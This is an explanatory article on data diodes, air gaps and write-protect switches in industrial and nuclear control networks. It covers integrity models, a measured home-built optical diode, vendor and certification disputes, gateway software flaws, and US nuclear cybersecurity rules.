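# Data diodes, write-protect switches and air gaps in safety-critical control networks

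## What it means to isolate a control network

Data diodes, write-protect switches and air gaps are physical means of keeping an attacker's data and commands away from the computers that run industrial plants. A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A write-protect switch is a switch, key or jumper meant to stop anyone from changing a device's program or settings. An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between one system and others. Operators of nuclear power stations, refineries and electricity grids use them, mostly alongside ordinary security software. A physical barrier does not depend on flawless code, so it might stop attackers whom software would not, though how far this is true depends on what each barrier blocks and what it leaves open.

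### A furnace and its two sets of computers

A furnace in an oil refinery heats crude oil before distillation. A sensor in the outlet pipe sends the oil's temperature to a controller, a small industrial computer that compares the reading with a target value (the set point) and adjusts the fuel valve to reach it. A central server sends set points to many such controllers and collects their readings, which operators watch on screens. Engineers write the controllers' programs on an engineering workstation and load them over the same wiring. The control network consists of all this equipment and the wiring that connects it. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the American standards institute NIST, describes much the same arrangement for refineries, power stations, chemical plants and waterworks.

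A furnace can also explode, so the plant has a safety system alongside the control network, with its own sensors, valves and a programmable computer called the safety controller. Its only job is to cut off the fuel if the pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. Because it has to work when everything else has failed, designers historically kept it physically separate and air-gapped from the rest of the plant, as NIST notes. Some newer designs connect it to the control network, which lets operators see its readings on their ordinary screens. The connection may also give an intruder in the control network a route to the safety system. An intruder who controls both can push the process towards danger and disable the equipment that would have stopped it.

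Plants rely on barriers partly because the equipment behind them is hard to defend in any other way. In *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, Chan and Zhou (2022) studied power-grid control systems (SCADA systems are control systems spread over many sites). Many of these have been running for decades, cannot check who sent a command, and have too little computing power for cryptography. Industrial equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and correcting its software can mean scheduling an outage weeks ahead. Even routine traffic can do harm. NIST describes a case in which someone ran a ping sweep, which checks which addresses on a network answer, on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm that had been on standby swung around 180 degrees.

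### Why anyone connects these networks

People outside a control network want data from it, which gives the plant a reason to connect it to other networks. Managers want to see what the plant is producing, and many modern control systems connect to the company network for that reason. Maintenance planners want equipment records so that they can replace a pump before it fails. Chan and Zhou point out that a power utility can find faults sooner and plan capacity better by combining readings from its equipment with data from smart meters and car chargers. Outside the company, a regulator may want readings, and people who live below a dam need to know how much water it is releasing.

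None of that requires sending anything into the control network, but other jobs do. Control centres send new set points to distant sites, staff log in to those sites to diagnose and repair faults, and software needs updates. These jobs make isolation difficult because a path that carries a legitimate update can also carry a malicious or faulty one. In 2008 the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia went into a 48-hour emergency shutdown after someone installed a software update on a single Windows computer. According to NIST, the computer reset data on the control system when it restarted, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water.

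### Four barriers and what enforces them

The usual way to isolate a control network is with a firewall, a device that sits on a two-way link and filters traffic by rules. The simplest firewalls check each packet's source and destination; more elaborate ones track earlier traffic or inspect the packet's contents, including commands in industrial protocols. Software enforces the rules, so the firewall fails if an attacker finds a flaw in that software or steals an administrator's password. It also fails if an administrator writes a bad rule, which happens fairly often.

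A rule that permits only outgoing connections still lets traffic flow both ways. Most connections need acknowledgements, so packets come back in over connections that computers inside have opened, and whoever controls the machine at the far end chooses what those packets contain. NIST observes that plants vary considerably in how they handle outgoing traffic, and advises them to consider making their outgoing rules as strict as their incoming ones.

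An air gap is the absence of a network link, and no mechanism enforces it. It blocks all network traffic while it lasts, but it ends when somebody fits a modem for a supplier or plugs in a laptop with its wireless card switched on. People also still need to move data across the gap. They do so with USB drives, a method that *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) calls cumbersome and insecure.

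A data diode is meant to let data out of the control network without providing a path back in. In the usual design, an optical fibre has a light source at the sending end and none at the receiving end, so data can travel back only if someone alters the hardware or runs another connection around it. Ordinary applications expect replies, so vendors sell the diode with software on each side that imitates the other side. The whole package is called a unidirectional gateway, though many writers, including NIST, use the two terms interchangeably. A flaw in the software can lose or garble data but cannot create a return path.

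Buyers have to check how a data diode enforces one-way traffic. Some vendors sell "logical" diodes, which rely on a small operating system to block return traffic that the hardware could still carry. Such a device should be classed with firewalls, even if its software is short enough to verify properly. Other designs add a reverse channel to a real diode, and Chan and Zhou think it highly uncertain that these keep the diode's advantage over a firewall.

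The write-protect switch protects a device, while the other three protect a connection. On many controllers the switch is a key. The controller runs its program when the key is in the "Run" position and accepts a new program in another position. NIST advises plants to leave the keys of controllers and safety systems in "Run" except when someone is actively programming them. Either hardware or software can enforce the switch, and the two designs can look identical from the front of the cabinet. With hardware enforcement, turning the key breaks a circuit that is needed to write to the memory. Otherwise the controller's own software reads the key's position and accepts or refuses the new program, so a flaw in that software may let a program through even when the key is in "Run". The more common failure is probably that someone leaves the key in the wrong position.

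### Rules in software and missing hardware

A firewall must receive a hostile packet to examine it. If the software that reads the packet contains the right kind of flaw, a carefully made packet can take control of the firewall and rewrite its rules. This is why Story and den Besten do not count a firewall as a data diode. Better software makes the attack harder but not impossible. The attacks that worry them most use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet corrected. Zero-days have been scarce enough that attackers saved them for valuable targets, but Story and den Besten add that artificial intelligence is speeding up the discovery of new ones.

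An attacker with complete control of the office network can compose any message but cannot send it back through an outward-pointing diode, because the diode has no transmitter on the office side and no message can add one. This protection doesn't depend on software rules, which an attacker could get past through a flaw in the software.

Isolation in this sense covers only messages travelling in one direction on one link. A technician with a screwdriver can undo it in minutes, and it may not hold against every attacker.

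### Biba's integrity model

The reasoning behind one-way links comes from work on military computers in the 1970s. Kenneth Biba set out the part that matters to a power station in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force (MITRE is a research contractor). A system has integrity, in his sense, if it goes on behaving as its maker intended. He gave an integrity level to every subject, meaning an active element such as a running program, and to every object, meaning a store of information such as a file. His "strict integrity policy" then has three rules:

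1. A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's own.
2. A subject may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own.
3. A subject may call on another subject to do something only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

Write il(x) for the integrity level of x. Rule 1 says that if s reads o, then il(s) ≤ il(o). Rule 2 says that if s modifies o, then il(o) ≤ il(s). Suppose information travels along a chain of objects o₁, o₂, …, oₙ₊₁, with a subject at each step reading one object and writing the next. At step i the rules give

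il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ)

and stringing the steps together gives il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). Information can stay at its level or sink, and no number of intermediaries will make it rise. If the safety controller has a high level and the office network a low one, nothing that starts in the office can end up in the controller. An outward diode enforces the first rule for one cable, since the safety side cannot read what it cannot receive. It remains free to write outward, as the second rule allows.

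The guarantee has two conditions, and most problems with real barriers arise because one of them isn't met. The first is that the protected system was sound to begin with. The MITRE report distinguishes external threats from internal ones by comparing them to threats to a person's health. A knife attack and food poisoned by someone else are both external threats, and keeping dangerous people away from the person and the kitchen prevents both. It doesn't help a person who neglects his own body. A safety controller that has a bug, or that was delivered with malicious code in it, faces the same kind of internal threat, which the report leaves to program verification.

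The other condition is completeness. The same report requires any mechanism that enforces a protection policy to cover every access, but a diode covers only the cable it sits on.

The report acknowledges that the strict policy also prevents the systems at the top from reading a great deal of information. It therefore describes a looser "ring policy", under which a subject may read anything but must check for itself that what it reads is harmless. A plant that scans a software update before installing it is in effect following the looser policy, so its safety depends on how well the scan detects harmful code.

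### Which way the diode points

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the work behind the mirror-image model for secrecy, in which a subject may read only at or below its own security level and write only at or above it. Information can then move only "upward", as MITRE summarises the policy, even when untrusted programs handle it.

An intelligence agency usually wants to keep secrets from getting out, so it points the diode inward. Reports and news can then flow from a less classified network into a more classified one, but nothing can flow back by the same link. Malicious software may also come in, but the agency accepts that risk because the software cannot send secrets out through the diode. A power station points the diode outward, so that temperature readings can leave but commands cannot enter through it. It accepts that readings may leak because they are seldom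 worth much to a thief, whereas a false command could wreck a turbine. Story and den Besten find diodes used for secrecy in military and intelligence work and for integrity in safety-critical industries.

A data diode blocks traffic in only one direction, so a network that uses one to keep attackers out can still leak data, and a network that uses one to keep data in can still receive malicious traffic. If a plant with an outward-pointing diode adds a second one pointing inward, say for software updates, it has a two-way connection again, though an attacker may find it inconvenient to use.

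### Five attack paths

An attacker's data or commands can reach a plant's systems in five ways:

- over a wired network;
- by wireless;
- on removable media and portable devices, such as USB drives and technicians' laptops;
- through the supply chain, inside equipment or software that was already malicious when the plant received it;
- by physical access, when someone walks up to the machine.

The table assumes that the firewall has sound rules, the air gap really exists, no other link bypasses the outward diode, and the write-protect switch works in hardware and is in the protected position.

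| Attack path | Firewall | Air gap | Outward data diode | Write-protect switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired network | Narrows it | Closes it | Closes it inward, on that link | Blocks changes to the program; other traffic still arrives |
| Wireless | Narrows it, if the traffic passes through the firewall | Closes it | Leaves it open | Blocks changes to the program |
| Removable media and portable devices | Leaves it open | Leaves it open, and makes people depend on it | Leaves it open, but removes the need to carry data out by hand | Blocks the last step, loading a program into the controller |
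| Supply chain | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Physical access | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Slows an intruder who lacks the key |

The diode's column shows that this expensive device closes only one of the five paths, and only inward. An attacker can use that path from another continent, at any hour and as many times as it takes, whereas the other four generally need somebody or something to come near the plant or its suppliers. Closing it limits who can attempt an attack and how often, though attacks remain possible. It also hinders the use of an implant (malicious software already running on the protected system). The implant may be able to send reports out through the diode, but its owner cannot answer by the same route.

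A write-protect switch differs from a data diode or an air gap because it is on the device itself, at the end of every path an attack could take. A malicious program that has crossed the air gap on a USB drive still has to get past the switch. But the switch protects only that device, not the operators' screens or the engineering workstation. Engineers also have to turn off the protection with a key whenever they make a legitimate change, and an implant on the workstation can wait until they do.

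## The optical data diode, built and measured

A data diode has no return path, which keeps commands out of a control network but also blocks the replies that ordinary network software waits for. Sending data through a diode therefore requires special software, and the makers of commercial diodes publish no figures on how reliable their software is. In 2026 Story and den Besten built a diode from about $70 of ordinary parts, sent terabytes of random data through it and counted what was lost.

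### Two converters, a splitter and electrical tape

A fibre converter is a small box with a copper network socket on one side and an optical transmit port and an optical receive port on the other. Story and den Besten used one for the sending computer and another for the receiving computer. In a normal link, two fibres join the boxes, each running from the transmit port of one to the receive port of the other. Leaving out the fibre that would carry light back to the sender should make the link a diode.

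In practice the link then fails to start, because a converter has to detect light at its receive port before it treats the link as live. In *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, Scott (2015) reports this problem with an earlier home-built diode. When he unplugged the return fibre, the link light went dark and Windows listed the connection as disconnected. He bought a third converter just to shine light into the empty port. Story and den Besten used a splitter, a passive part that divides one beam into two. Half of the sender's light goes to the receiver and the other half loops back into the sender's own receive port, so the sender's converter detects light and completes its start-up negotiation.

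The receiving converter still has a working transmitter. No fibre runs from it, and Story and den Besten covered the port with electrical tape as well. To reverse the link, somebody would have to peel off the tape and run a fibre from that port to the sender's receive port, which no program on the receiving computer can do. Commercial designs remove the spare parts altogether. In the typical product that Ginter, in *Unidirectional Security Gateways*, described to a physics conference in 2013, the transmitting box contains no optical receiver and the receiving box no transmitter, so moving fibres around would achieve nothing. (Ginter works for Waterfall Security, which sells such products.)

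The test rig also had an ordinary two-way cable between the two computers so that the sender could control the receiver during the experiment. Software settings kept the test data on the diode, and Story and den Besten checked this by watching the converters' activity lights. The cable is harmless in a study of packet loss, but in a plant it would cancel the protection even if the diode worked perfectly.

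### Networking without replies

Most network traffic uses TCP. To open a TCP connection, the sender makes a request, the receiver agrees, and the sender confirms. During the transfer, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode carries the opening request but has no return path for the reply, so the connection never opens. Software for diodes instead uses UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without waiting for the receiver to agree.

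Even a UDP packet needs a hardware address, which is separate from the IP address that programs use. The sender normally finds the receiver's hardware address with ARP (Address Resolution Protocol), by broadcasting a request that the machine with the given IP address answers. Like TCP, ARP fails across a diode because no reply can return. Either an administrator has to enter the receiver's hardware address on the sender by hand, or the program has to send to a broadcast address, which every machine on the link accepts. Story and den Besten's own programs can broadcast, but two of the existing programs they tested, UDPcast and lidi, need the manual entry.

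Many UDP applications expect replies too. Scott tried TFTP, a basic file-transfer protocol, and found that the Windows version sends one packet, waits for an acknowledgement, resends the packet a few times if none arrives, and then stops. He wrote a replacement that pauses for ten milliseconds after each packet and then sends the next without waiting for an acknowledgement. TFTP also lets the receiver choose a port number for the transfer and report it to the sender, so he had to fix that number in advance at both ends. His program sends 512 bytes at a time, so the pauses limit it to about 51 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a file of one gigabit (Gbit), the size that Story and den Besten used, would take around 41 minutes.

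If packet 57 goes missing despite Scott's pauses, the receiver may detect the gap but can't request the packet again. The software must either lose almost no data or send spare data before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

### Where the packets went missing

In each trial, Story and den Besten sent 1 Gbit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared checksums of the sent and received copies. They ran 10,000 trials for every combination of settings. To find where losses came from, they first wrote a bare program called minimal, whose core is 44 lines long. It has no error correction, so a single lost packet makes the transfer fail, and it can record exactly which packets were lost.

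In the Linux tests, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, which discarded them because the program was reading too slowly. The operating system holds arriving packets in a buffer until the program collects them. On Linux that buffer is 213 kilobytes by default, and data arriving at 1 Gbit per second fills it in about 1.7 milliseconds. If the program is busy for longer than that, perhaps writing earlier data to a disc, the operating system discards the packets that arrive next. Losses therefore tend to come in clusters. The few losses with other causes, about one packet in 50 million, were also clustered, and the affected trials lost between one and 109 packets.

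Three changes helped on Linux: a separate thread for writing the data out, a larger buffer (which needs administrator rights) and larger packets. Only 9.85% of transfers succeeded when packets small enough to fit a standard Ethernet frame were sent at full speed, but 99.95% succeeded with packets of 65,507 bytes, the largest that UDP allows. Larger packets reduce the receiving program's work because there are fewer of them to process.

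Sending data more slowly did not always make transfers more reliable, contrary to advice in earlier research. When one thread did both the reading and the writing, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62% at half a gigabit per second. Results also differed on Apple computers, where the largest packets were less reliable than smaller ones in some settings. Anyone who installs a home-built diode would have to test it on the machines it will connect.

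The existing open-source programs were unreliable with their default settings. The simplest, netcat, completed 93.89% of its transfers and has no setting that would improve this. UDPcast and lidi use forward error correction, in which the sender computes extra repair packets from the data and the receiver can rebuild lost packets if enough of the others arrive. Both became reliable with more repair data. Story and den Besten then used what they had learned to write pydiode, which repeats the data instead. The table gives their Linux results.

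| Program | Success at full speed with little or no protection | Fastest setting without a failure | Average time for 1 Gbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | None | – |
| UDPcast | 78.79% (no repair data) | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, at 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 99.29% (2% repair data) | 50% repair data | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | 99.62% (each packet once) | Each packet twice, at full speed | 2.35 s |

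pydiode took 46% longer than lidi, but it has only 1,887 lines of code. lidi has 3,592 lines of its own and relies on outside libraries with another 887,355. Hardly anyone will check those libraries before running lidi inside a control network.

"Without a failure" means no failures in 10,000 attempts. By a standard statistical rule, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate after no failures in n trials is about 3/n, here 3 in 10,000. A link sending such files back to back at pydiode's speed would complete nearly 37,000 transfers a day, so the result is consistent with as many as 11 failures a day. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited, and UDPcast's receiver was once still running hours after it had apparently missed the opening packet. pydiode ends by sending a checksum, which lets the receiver detect a bad transfer, but the sender gets no notice of the failure.

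### Sending every packet twice

By default, pydiode groups packets into chunks of 100 and sends each whole chunk twice before moving on to the next. A one-gigabit transfer is 125,000,000 bytes. At up to 65,507 bytes per packet, it needs 1,909 packets (125,000,000 / 65,507 ≈ 1,908.2), which make 19 full chunks and a last one of nine. The sender therefore transmits 3,818 data packets.

If the places in one chunk's transmission are numbered from 0 to 199, packet k occupies places k and k + 100. An unbroken run of losses destroys both copies only if it covers both places, which takes at least 101 lost packets, so any single run of up to 100 is harmless. Sending each packet twice in succession would also have doubled the traffic, but a run of two losses could then have ruined the transfer.

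Beyond 100, the outcome depends on where the run starts. If it starts exactly where a chunk's second copy begins, the first copy has already arrived, and the next chunk's second copy is still to come. Even 200 losses in a row then do no damage. Counting the starting places, for a run that begins at random somewhere in the full chunks, gives

- P(transfer fails) = 0 if L ≤ 100
- P(transfer fails) = (L − 1)/200 if 101 ≤ L ≤ 200
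- P(transfer fails) = 1 if L > 200

Story and den Besten chose chunks of 100 packets because they had seen losses in clusters of up to 80. One Linux trial lost 109 packets for unexplained reasons, and if those packets were consecutive, a run that long would defeat the default setting about 54% of the time. Two short runs can also defeat it if they hit both copies of the same packet. The last chunk looks weaker because it has only nine packets. Unless the program pads it, the two copies of each packet are nine places apart, and ten losses in a row there would remove both copies of a packet.

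At 1 Gbit per second, 100 of these packets take about 52 milliseconds to send, so the receiver can lose everything for that long and still recover. With each packet sent once, pydiode took 1.21 seconds and failed in 38 transfers out of 10,000. With each sent twice, it took 2.35 seconds and never failed, but the rate of useful data fell by about half, from 826 to 426 Mbit per second. A plant with 10,000 sensors, each producing 100 bytes a second, would need 8 Mbit per second. Most control networks probably have enough capacity to send everything several times.

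### Server copies on both sides of the fibre

Office staff want to open a familiar program and look up the furnace's temperature, which reliable file transfer alone doesn't let them do. Commercial unidirectional gateways add this ability. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry, taken from Revision 3 of its Special Publication 800-82, describes them as a combination of hardware and software. The hardware can carry data in one direction but has no physical means of returning any, while the software copies databases and imitates the servers and devices on the other side.

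Ginter explains how a plant copies its historian, the database that stores its readings over time. The plant runs one historian inside the control network and a second outside it. A program on the inside logs in to the first historian like any other user, requests its data and sends the results through the diode. A program on the outside receives the results and inserts them into the second historian. Office staff query the second historian as they would the original, and their queries never leave the office side.

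Controllers and other devices have no database to copy, so the gateway imitates them. Many use Modbus, an open industrial protocol in which one machine requests values from another. The inside program collects all of a controller's values and sends them across the diode. The outside program stores them and responds to Modbus requests as the controller would. If somebody in the office sends this imitation a new set point, the command does not reach the real controller.

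Chan and Zhou describe another method, which works on connections instead of whole servers. A proxy inside the control network completes the TCP exchange with the machine that wants to send, and a second proxy outside opens a new connection to the destination. The sending machine gets its acknowledgements from the inside proxy, so they confirm only that the data reached that proxy. If the fibre breaks, the machine keeps receiving acknowledgements for data that never arrives. Ginter notes that a control system behind a gateway can't detect whether the receiving box is switched on. Someone on the office side has to watch for missing data and phone the plant.

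### "Diode" against "gateway"

Vendors disagree about what to call these products. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells diodes, claims in its sales document *Data Diodes and "Unidirectional Gateways"* (2020) that competitors coined "unidirectional gateway" for technology that began as two-way equipment and fails the certification standards for true diodes. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* describes the diode as an older, cruder product, often with little software, and the gateway as its successor. On an undated web page, Waterfall calls the diode "the floor" on which gateway software stands and credits the distinction to NIST, although NIST's entry defines only the gateway.

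Owl's claim about certification isn't true in general. Fernández Otero (2024) submitted a product by a third vendor, OPSWAT, for certification, and *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* describes it as both a "unidirectional security gateway" and an optical diode. In *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*, Owl Cyber Defense has since distinguished "simple" diodes, which don't filter protocols in hardware, from diodes that do, and says the US government considers the simple ones inferior.

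Waterfall's warnings about hardware are more useful to a buyer, even though Waterfall benefits from them. Some products enforce one direction by cutting wires in a copper Ethernet cable. According to Waterfall, modern network hardware that detects a single pair of wires may switch to a mode in which both ends take turns sending over it. The company also argues that electrical isolation can't guarantee one-way flow, because every circuit is a loop, and that an optical design is hard to check if the transmitting and receiving electronics share a circuit board. A buyer has to examine a product's parts, not just its name, to know which way data can flow.

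### What a certificate covers

Governments use laboratories to check security products under an international standard called Common Criteria. The vendor writes a "security target", which defines the exact product, the threats it should counter and the conditions assumed to hold. The evaluators then test whether the product meets the claims in the target. The result includes an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly the evaluators checked those claims, so a product can reach the top level for a very narrow claim.

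The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* (2006) describes Tenix's diode, which carried data from a less secret network into a more secret one and was claimed to let nothing leak back. A commercial laboratory evaluated the original model. When Tenix brought out a gigabit version, the US National Security Agency (NSA) examined the changes at a depth that the official validator judged equal to level 7. The new version used transceivers, which can both send and receive. Tenix had grounded one half of each so that it could only send or only receive, and the evaluators verified that the finished device matched this design. It is therefore possible to check electronics that combine both functions, though the evaluators needed the schematics to do so.

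The evaluation covered almost nothing around that device. The evaluators did not assess the software that moves the data or the servers at either end. They did not test whether the less secret side could corrupt the secret side's data or overwhelm that side with traffic. They also assumed that staff were honest and trained, that the room was secure, that there was protection against anyone picking up stray emissions, and that the two networks had no other connection.

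A power station that installed such a diode to send data outward would put its control network on the side that the validation report calls "low". The diode must let no light pass from the office back to the plant. The evaluators confirmed this same property for the sake of secrecy, so their finding is useful to the station even though they never examined the device for use in a plant.

OPSWAT's evaluation, aimed at level 4 with some additions, covers more. It includes the modified optical parts and the programs that send and receive over the fibre, but not the connectors that handle industrial protocols, the configuration database or the web page administrators use to set everything up. The evaluators could again assume that the diode was the only channel between the networks and that no one with physical access would try to bypass it.

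### Flaws in the gateway software

Security researchers have found serious faults in this outer software. In May 2026 the industrial security company Nozomi Networks disclosed in *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command* (2026) that anyone able to reach the web console of Waterfall's WF-500 gateway could run commands on it without logging in. Nozomi scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It affected both the sending and the receiving computer, and Waterfall fixed it in a later version. *CVE-2025-41281* (2026), an entry in the American vulnerability database NVD, describes another flaw from the same research. An attacker who already controlled the sending computer could run code on the receiving one if the gateway was set up to copy a MySQL database.

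Neither flaw lets an attacker send anything backwards through the fibre. An attacker in the office could take over the receiving computer and falsify or delete everything the office sees of the plant, but would still have no transmitter pointing towards the control network. Only machines on the control network side can reach the sending computer's console, unless the plant has connected both consoles to one administration network. That connection bypasses the diode, and an attacker could then use the flaw on the sending side to get into the control network.

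Other products have had similar trouble. The Fox-IT DataDiode had a path traversal flaw, in which a specially made file name causes the software to save a file outside its intended folder. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), a remote attacker could use the flaw to run code on the downstream computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023) gives it a severity of 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024) records the same type of flaw in DataFlowX's DataDiodeX. Arbit, another diode maker, had to tell customers to upgrade the server on the sending side of its product or shut down part of it.

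The harm such a flaw can do depends on which way the diode points. In a plant with an outward diode, the downstream computer is in the office, so the control network is no worse off. In an intelligence agency with an inward diode, the downstream computer is on the protected side, and a flaw like Fox-IT's lets an outsider run a program there that can delete or spoil files, though it can't send them out. Fernández Otero argues that one-way flow still stops most attacks in the permitted direction, because most need feedback from the target. An attacker who can prepare the whole attack in advance doesn't need it.

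In 2015 Scott knew of no reported case of anyone making a hardware diode carry traffic in both directions, and none of the flaws above changes that. The flaws are fairly good evidence for the one-way guarantee, since the fibre still carried data in only one direction when the software around it failed badly. The evidence on reliability is thinner. Story and den Besten tested free programs on desktop hardware, and they suggest comparing these with commercial products in future work. Their Apple machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of continuous sending.

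### Ways round a working diode

Information can return to the plant through people. Chan and Zhou expect that when an analysis of the outgoing data shows a need for action in the control network, a person will pass the request on. Ginter describes a similar arrangement for remote support, in which the gateway sends out pictures of an operator's screen and a specialist elsewhere gives advice by telephone. The diode doesn't check whether the outgoing readings are true. As Chan and Zhou point out, a compromised device can give a distorted picture of the system and prompt operators to take disruptive action. An attacker in the office could do something similar by altering the copied historian. Ginter says that attacks on the copy don't matter to the industrial process. This is right as far as network traffic goes, but an attack can still affect the furnace if an engineer reads a false temperature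 on the copy and telephones the control room to have the fuel turned up. The plant's operators can catch the error by checking their own screens first, provided that those are still correct.

Some plants also install a link for inbound traffic. Scott suggests a diode pointing into the plant for virus definitions, Windows updates and patches. The control network is then downstream of that second diode and has the same exposure as the intelligence agency. An attacker who can tamper with an update outside can get a program inside, and that program can use the outward diode to send back feedback that a single inward diode would have blocked.

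Owl's ReCon puts two diodes in one box, one for each direction. Owl claims that the pair, with unalterable controls on the types of data allowed each way, is as secure as any unidirectional gateway and simpler to run. It adds that only the protected side can open a connection, but the same is true of a firewall that permits only outgoing connections, and replies still come in. A filter built into hardware does have one real advantage over a firewall, because an attacker can't rewrite its rules. But a filter for types of data will presumably pass any message of the right type, including a well-formed order to heat the furnace to a dangerous temperature. Owl itself quotes an unnamed competitor's related objection that most attacks travel inside the contents of a connection. Chan and Zhou, who sell neither product, seem right to doubt such reverse channels, because even if a pair of diodes is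 an unusually good filter, its security depends on what it lets through.

An installer can also undo the protection by mistake, by connecting the two boxes the wrong way round or leaving in place a maintenance cable like the one on Story and den Besten's test bench. The diode shows no fault in either case, and the office keeps getting its data over the cable. Both the Tenix and the OPSWAT evaluations assume that no such cable exists, and no laboratory can verify that for a plant it has never visited. Someone has to trace every connection that crosses the boundary, and again after each change to the network.

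## The rules for American nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has required plants since 2009 to protect their computers against attack. Its regulation does not mention data diodes and lets each plant choose its barrier. But nearly every American plant based its security plan on an industry template that calls for one-way devices, and the plan binds the plant once the NRC approves it. The obligation to use a physical barrier therefore comes mostly from these plans, and its strength depends on how well inspectors check them.

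### A regulation, a guide and a template

In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered plants to deal with certain weaknesses in their computers, including modem connections. A second order in 2003 added to the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and told plants to prepare for more kinds of cyberattack. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022) gives this history. The detailed requirements of both orders are not public.

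The public regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, followed in March 2009, according to a timeline by Sandia National Laboratories (2026). It covers computers and networks that support safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with support equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. According to the NRC's summary, plants must protect these systems from attacks that alter or destroy data or software, expose confidential data, block access or disrupt operation. Each plant must identify the devices that need protection, which the NRC calls critical digital assets, and defend them in several layers so that an attack does not succeed just because one layer fails. In 2010 the Commission decided that the rule also covers equipment in the non-nuclear part of a plant if it is relevant to radiological safety.

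The regulation requires "high assurance" of protection, but the Commission treats this as equivalent to "reasonable assurance", so the requirement is less strict than it sounds. The protection need only cover attackers up to the design basis threat, which the NRC (2026) has described as focused on non-state actors. A plant can therefore comply without showing that it could withstand a foreign intelligence service. A diode works the same way whoever the attacker is, so it may give more protection on its one link than the law requires.

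The NRC published Regulatory Guide 5.71 (RG 5.71) in January 2010 to help plants comply. A regulatory guide describes a method that the agency's staff will accept, but a plant may use a different method if it can justify doing so. In *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, Gavrilas told the commissioners that her office had published the revised guide on February 3, 2023. The NRC's 2022 document is the draft of that revision.

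The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents nuclear companies in policy matters, wrote the industry's own alternative, a template called NEI 08-09 that a plant can adapt into a security plan. The NRC endorsed the April 2010 version. *What Is NEI 08-09*, a summary by the security vendor Tripwire, describes one-way devices that separate the highest-risk levels from all the others. According to NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, plants protect critical systems with either air gaps or hardware devices that isolate them from office computers.

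Fifty-four of the 55 operating plants based their cybersecurity plans on NEI 08-09 and one used RG 5.71, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors hold each plant to its own approved plan.

| Document | Legal force | One-way devices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Binding on every plant | Leaves the choice of barrier to the plant |
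| RG 5.71 | Voluntary | Accepts one-way flow as part of a method and prefers hardware to enforce it |
| NEI 08-09 | Voluntary until a plant builds its plan on it | Calls for them around the levels with the highest risk |
| The plant's approved plan | Binding on that plant | Requires whatever the plant has promised |

### What the guide allows between levels

RG 5.71 recommends a defensive architecture, which divides the plant's systems into security levels and controls the data flow between them. Its example has five levels, from 4 (the most secure) down to 0. The most important function a system supports determines its level. These are integrity levels in Biba's sense, and information should flow only downward between the upper levels, as in his strict policy.

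The NRC's 2022 draft sets this central condition: "Only one-way data flow is allowed from Level 4 to Level 3". The same limit applies between Level 3 and Level 2. Where an architecture needs one-way communication, the draft calls hardware "the preferred means of implementation". Its example is effectively an optical diode with the transmitter in the higher level.

Because the draft uses "preferred" rather than "required", a plant could propose a one-way link enforced by software, such as a vendor's "logical" diode, and try to justify it to the NRC. Under the draft, a plant should also refuse by default any connection that a computer at a lower level starts to a critical asset at a higher one, and permit exceptions only with a full justification and a risk analysis. No such connection could work across a real diode, so this provision matters only at boundaries where the equipment can carry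 traffic inward. The guide as a whole is therefore looser than its sentence about one-way flow suggests on its own.

### From the reactor to the corporate office

A pressure reading from a reactor's cooling system starts at Level 4. The plant's protection system compares the reading with a fixed limit and, if the pressure passes that limit, drops the control rods to shut down the reactor. No one outside Level 4 needs to take part in that decision, but many people outside it want to know the pressure.

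Suppose the plant has a computer at Level 3 that gathers readings from the whole site and another at Level 2 that holds a historian for the engineers. A pressure reading crosses one data diode from Level 4 to Level 3 and a second from Level 3 to Level 2, where gateway software enters it in the historian. Level 1 is the company's business network. The guide's one-way condition does not apply between Levels 2 and 1, so a firewall can stand there, and an analyst in the corporate office can query the historian through it to see the pressure. Another firewall separates the business network from the internet at Level 0.

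The levels correspond loosely to a plant's physical zones, which run from the vital area around the most important equipment to land open to the public. But a computer can sit outside the zone that matches its level, so the network boundary may not follow the plant's fences and guarded doors.

An attacker on the internet meets these barriers in reverse order. He might get through both firewalls with a stolen password or an unknown flaw in their software, and more skill would improve his chances. At Level 2 he could falsify the engineers' copy of the pressure reading, but the outer diode would stop him from going further, however skilled he was. If somebody runs a cable around the outer diode, the inner one still protects Level 4. The two diodes are less independent if the same contractor installed both, because he may have left the same kind of maintenance cable at each.

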